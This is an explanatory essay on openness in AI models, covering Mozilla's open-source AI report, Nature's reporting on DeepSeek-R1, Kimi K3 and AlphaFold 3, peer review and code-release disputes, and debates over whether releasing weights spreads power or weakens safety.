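Like most of the best-known makers, Meta releases a model's weights without the means to rebuild the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), its report, found that none of them came with the data recipe that the OSI's definition requires. Somewhat confusingly, the report prints the ten points of the OSI's older definition for software beside this finding. Those points do not mention training data, and the requirement comes from the 2024 definition for AI.

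Many people use open-weight models even without a published training recipe. Eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Licences have improved more than disclosure has. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that five of the ten most-used models in the first edition of Mozilla's report, from July, had OSI-approved licences, but that this does not mean they meet the OSI's definition of open-source AI.

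Mozilla's finding applies to prominent releases, not to every model. A public consortium in Switzerland trained Apertus on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. The Allen Institute for AI continues to release all three for Olmo (formerly spelled OLMo). The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study that depended on this openness. Researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and then used copies of the model saved during training to track how it memorised and forgot them.

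## What else has Nature published on open and closed models?

Since 2023 *Nature* has published several arguments for open models, a warning about releasing weights, and a paper on a Google DeepMind model, published without the model's code or weights. These pieces don't follow a single editorial line, because different people write them. Reporters write the news stories and quote outside scientists. The journal gives its own opinion in unsigned editorials. Outside authors write the World View columns, Comments and Perspectives. Scientists, some of whom work for AI companies, write the research papers.

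Secondhand reports often blur these differences. China Daily's *Chinese AI model Kimi K2 marks 'another DeepSeek moment'* (2025), a Xinhua report, said the journal had "hailed" the new model, but *Nature* had actually run a news story about researchers' enthusiasm for it.

### Openness for science

In the 2023 World View column *Why open-source generative AI models are an ethical way forward for science*, Arthur Spirling, a political and data scientist then at New York University, made the scientific case for openness. According to ChemistryViews' summary of the column, *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he objected that researchers cannot tell which documents a company used to train a closed model, and that the company may change the data or its business model at any time. OpenAI, for example, withdrew Codex in 2023.

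Spirling wanted governments to fund large collaborations, like CERN in particle physics, to build open-source models for research. The Swiss model Apertus comes close to what he had in mind. But he also thought scientists might need to be cautious about releasing such models to the public. He aimed to give researchers access, which is narrower than letting anyone download the weights.

Much of *Nature*'s later news coverage was about companies' models instead. In January 2025 Gibney reported on R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, which works through problems in steps before it answers. It matched OpenAI's o1 on some tasks in chemistry, mathematics and coding. In a blog post about the story, *China's cheap, open AI model DeepSeek thrills scientists*, CLÉiRIGh (2025) quotes the AI researcher Mario Krenn, who called DeepSeek's openness "quite remarkable" and described OpenAI's models as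 "essentially black boxes". The comparison is fair, but OpenAI is a low standard for openness. DeepSeek had published R1's weights and a description of its methods, whereas OLMo's developers had also published their training data and code.

The January story also described open-weight models more accurately than *Nature* had in June 2024, when it wrote that outsiders could not "inspect or customize" them. Gibney explained in the January story that researchers could study and build on open-weight models, as New Atlas reported.

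In the summer of 2025, *Nature*'s reporters covered Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release. A story on Kimi K3, K2's much larger successor, followed on 21 July 2026. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language summary, *全球瞭望丨英媒：中国新开源模型让科学家印象深刻* (2026), scientists quoted in the story were impressed by the model's size and abilities. Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology said the gap between open-weight models and the leading American closed ones seemed narrower than ever. The summary also says that researchers could download and modify K3 for free, though Moonshot had not disclosed how it trained the model. The statement about downloading was slightly premature, because Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July but did not release the weights until 27 July, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model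 economics*.

In August 2026 *Nature* published a Comment on running public models locally, on one's own computers. A scientist who does this can keep confidential data in the laboratory and use the same version of a model throughout a project. This is practical for small models. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to half a byte per weight, as is common, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and would need about 1.4 terabytes at the same compression, so most laboratories would have to rent the hardware or use somebody else's service, even though the weights are free.

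*Nature*'s stories on R1 and K3 both used the term "open weight", which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had recommended. Their ranking may not have prompted this, because the term was already in use and Gibney had explained it in the June 2024 article. Usage elsewhere remained loose. For example, Xinhua's headline calls K3 "open source", although the article describes an open-weight model.

### What peer review added to DeepSeek-R1

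Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had complained that companies announce models in blog posts and skip peer review. DeepSeek did put its R1 model through peer review, and *Nature* published the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025, eight months after the preprint. The journal put the referees' reports online with the paper and ran an editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), with a subtitle about "why peer review is good for AI models".

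Gibney covered the paper in a news story that Scientific American also published as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. She wrote that R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. That depends on what counts as major, because BloomZ had a full mark for a peer-reviewed paper in the 2024 ranking, though it had far less commercial impact than R1. People had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, 10.9 million times by September 2025.

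The paper explains DeepSeek's method in detail. To train R1-Zero, an early version, the company gave a model questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and had it write 16 responses to each. A program checked whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. DeepSeek then adjusted the model's weights so that responses scoring above the average of the 16 became more likely and those scoring below it became less likely. DeepSeek did not show the model examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

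In response to peer reviewers, DeepSeek described the model in less humanlike terms and added details about safety and the kinds of training data. The supplementary material gave the cost of training R1 for the first time, about US$294,000. That figure excludes the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had already spent on the base model.

The referees also raised a suspicion, reported in the press, that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, though its base model had learned from web pages, which include text written by other AI systems. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the reply as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but he said other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested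 it works without OpenAI's data.

Those replications are good evidence that DeepSeek's method works, but they cannot show what DeepSeek used. Only the full training data could show that, and the company published just samples, statistics and an account of how it produced the data. For example, Guo and colleagues report training a program that judges helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another that judges safety on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek disclosed far more than Meta, which described Llama 2's base data in one vague sentence, but far less than the makers of OLMo.

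The review also did not explain how R1 solves a given problem. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes that this is still unclear even though the training approach is now public. Open weights at least let other researchers investigate the question.

### AlphaFold 3 and Nature's own code policy

A month before its article on the ranking, *Nature* faced a dispute over its own standards of openness. On 8 May 2024 it published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, a paper from Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules, including DNA and drugs. Biologists could download its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, and had built many tools on it, but they could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website that allowed ten predictions a day, barred commercial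 use and accepted a limited range of molecules.

Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in a letter to the editors, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They revealed that one of them, Roland Dunbrack, had refereed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. They also objected that the website could not make predictions for new drug-like molecules, so nobody could test one of the paper's central claims. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps that a computer cannot run. The scientists estimated that turning it into a working program would take months, and said that even then it might be impossible to validate the results fully. More than 1,000 people eventually signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

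Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal tries to make code available but accepts exceptions, and that its editors consider many factors, including biosecurity. When it makes an exception, she said, it works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. *Nature* then argued in an editorial on 22 May that publishing peer-reviewed research from companies helps share and verify knowledge, and that its policy lets editors decide whether authors must release all their code.

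The biosecurity argument is weak in this case. In the opinion piece *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, Johnson (2024), a computer science student who works on proteins, points out that DeepMind had given a commercial reason. Pushmeet Kohli, the company's head of AI science, had told a *Nature* reporter that it wanted to avoid compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. Johnson also describes an earlier compromise. When DeepMind published AlphaMissense, a model for studying genetic diseases, in *Science*, it released the code but held back parts of the model to prevent unsafe use.

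The editorial's argument is better. If journals turned companies away, the companies might publish less, and the AlphaFold 3 paper contained a lot of information. But verification was the weakest part of *Nature*'s case, because its own referee had not been able to run the program. R1's referees were in a much better position because anyone could already download the model.

AlphaFold 3 was almost the reverse of Llama, whose weights were public but whose training data was not. DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaFold 3, which its spin-off hoped to profit from. But it listed the scientific datasets behind the model, all of them public, and gave the dates it downloaded the main ones. It had little reason to hide them, as the protein structures came from a public archive that its competitors could use too.

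After the protest letter had more than 500 signatures, DeepMind quickly promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024. In *Addendum*, a note that *Nature* attached to the paper later that month, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) specified that this was "inference code", which runs a trained model but does not train one. Goddard (2024) reported in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, a message to a software mailing list, that the licence ruled out commercial use and that people had to apply for the weights and wait two or three days for approval.

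Goddard quoted *Nature*'s headline that day as "AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source". This was wrong by the Open Source Initiative's standard, which requires an open-source licence to allow commercial use. The journal apparently corrected the headline, since Human Progress reproduces an extract from *Nature* under the title *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. According to the extract, only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights. Access to AlphaFold 3 was roughly like the access Meta offered for Llama 2, but on stricter terms.

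Outsiders have since produced a model of the same kind, OpenFold3, described in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. In a news story for *Nature*, Callaway (2026) reported on a newer model that Isomorphic keeps for itself. One scientist he quoted hoped that others could match and eventually surpass it by making better use of existing data.

### Does openness spread power?

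In their letter about AlphaFold 3, Wankowicz and colleagues wrote that training such models is becoming too expensive for universities, which leaves much of the research to companies. Releasing the code would not solve this problem. Widder and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole industry in their November 2024 Perspective, which examines the data, labour, software frameworks and computing power AI depends on, as well as the models. They accept that an open model can be more transparent and that people can reuse and extend it. But they conclude that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in the industry, and that companies often use talk of "open" AI in ways that increase it.

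Some scientists in *Nature*'s story on Kimi K3 were more optimistic. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, said that researchers would have many open-weight and closed models to choose from, and that K3 proved AI would not be a winner-takes-all market. DeepSeek's costs partly support his view. The company spent about $6.3 million on R1 and its base model, while Gibney reported that rival models were thought to have cost tens of millions.

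Walsh is probably right about competition between the makers of models, but this doesn't refute Widder and colleagues. A research group that downloads K3 still depends on expensive hardware to run it and on Moonshot's willingness to release the next version. Companies can easily change their minds about releasing models, as Meta did when it kept the first Muse Spark closed in April 2026. A group with the training code and data is less dependent, but must still pay for the computing power to use them. The openness ranking cannot show who could afford to rebuild the model.

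### Weights that nobody can recall

Researchers value open weights because they can keep a model indefinitely, whatever its maker does, but this is also central to the case against releasing them. In *Nature* in 2025, Yarin Gal and Stephen Casper warned that a company cannot recall weights it has published, and that users can remove the model's safeguards. The maker of a closed model can correct a fault for everyone at once, block a user or withdraw the model.

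DeepSeek concedes part of this in its *Nature* paper, where Guo and colleagues write that further training of a public model could compromise its safety protections. They rate R1's own safety as moderate, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as much better when the model runs with a separate "risk control system". Anyone who runs the downloaded weights can leave that system out. A licence that forbids harmful uses, like BloomZ's, offers only limited protection, because someone who intends harm can ignore it.

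This is a serious argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but companies can also use safety as an excuse. Widder and colleagues observe that powerful actors promote both the claim that open AI benefits democracy and the claim that it threatens safety to shape policy. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse already suspected that model makers kept quiet about their data for legal reasons. The AlphaFold 3 dispute gives some support to such suspicions, since the journal mentioned biosecurity while the company talked about its commercial interests.

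Safety is an especially poor explanation for Meta's decision to withhold a description of Llama's training data. Meta had already released the weights, which are what a malicious user would need. The description would mainly have helped researchers check the model for bias, copied test questions and other faults.

The risk also depends on a model's dangerous abilities and how easily users can remove its safeguards, but none of the ranking's 14 features covers either. OLMo 7B, which came first, is tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 would lose points for its undisclosed training, but it has 400 times as many weights and could be far more useful to someone planning harm.
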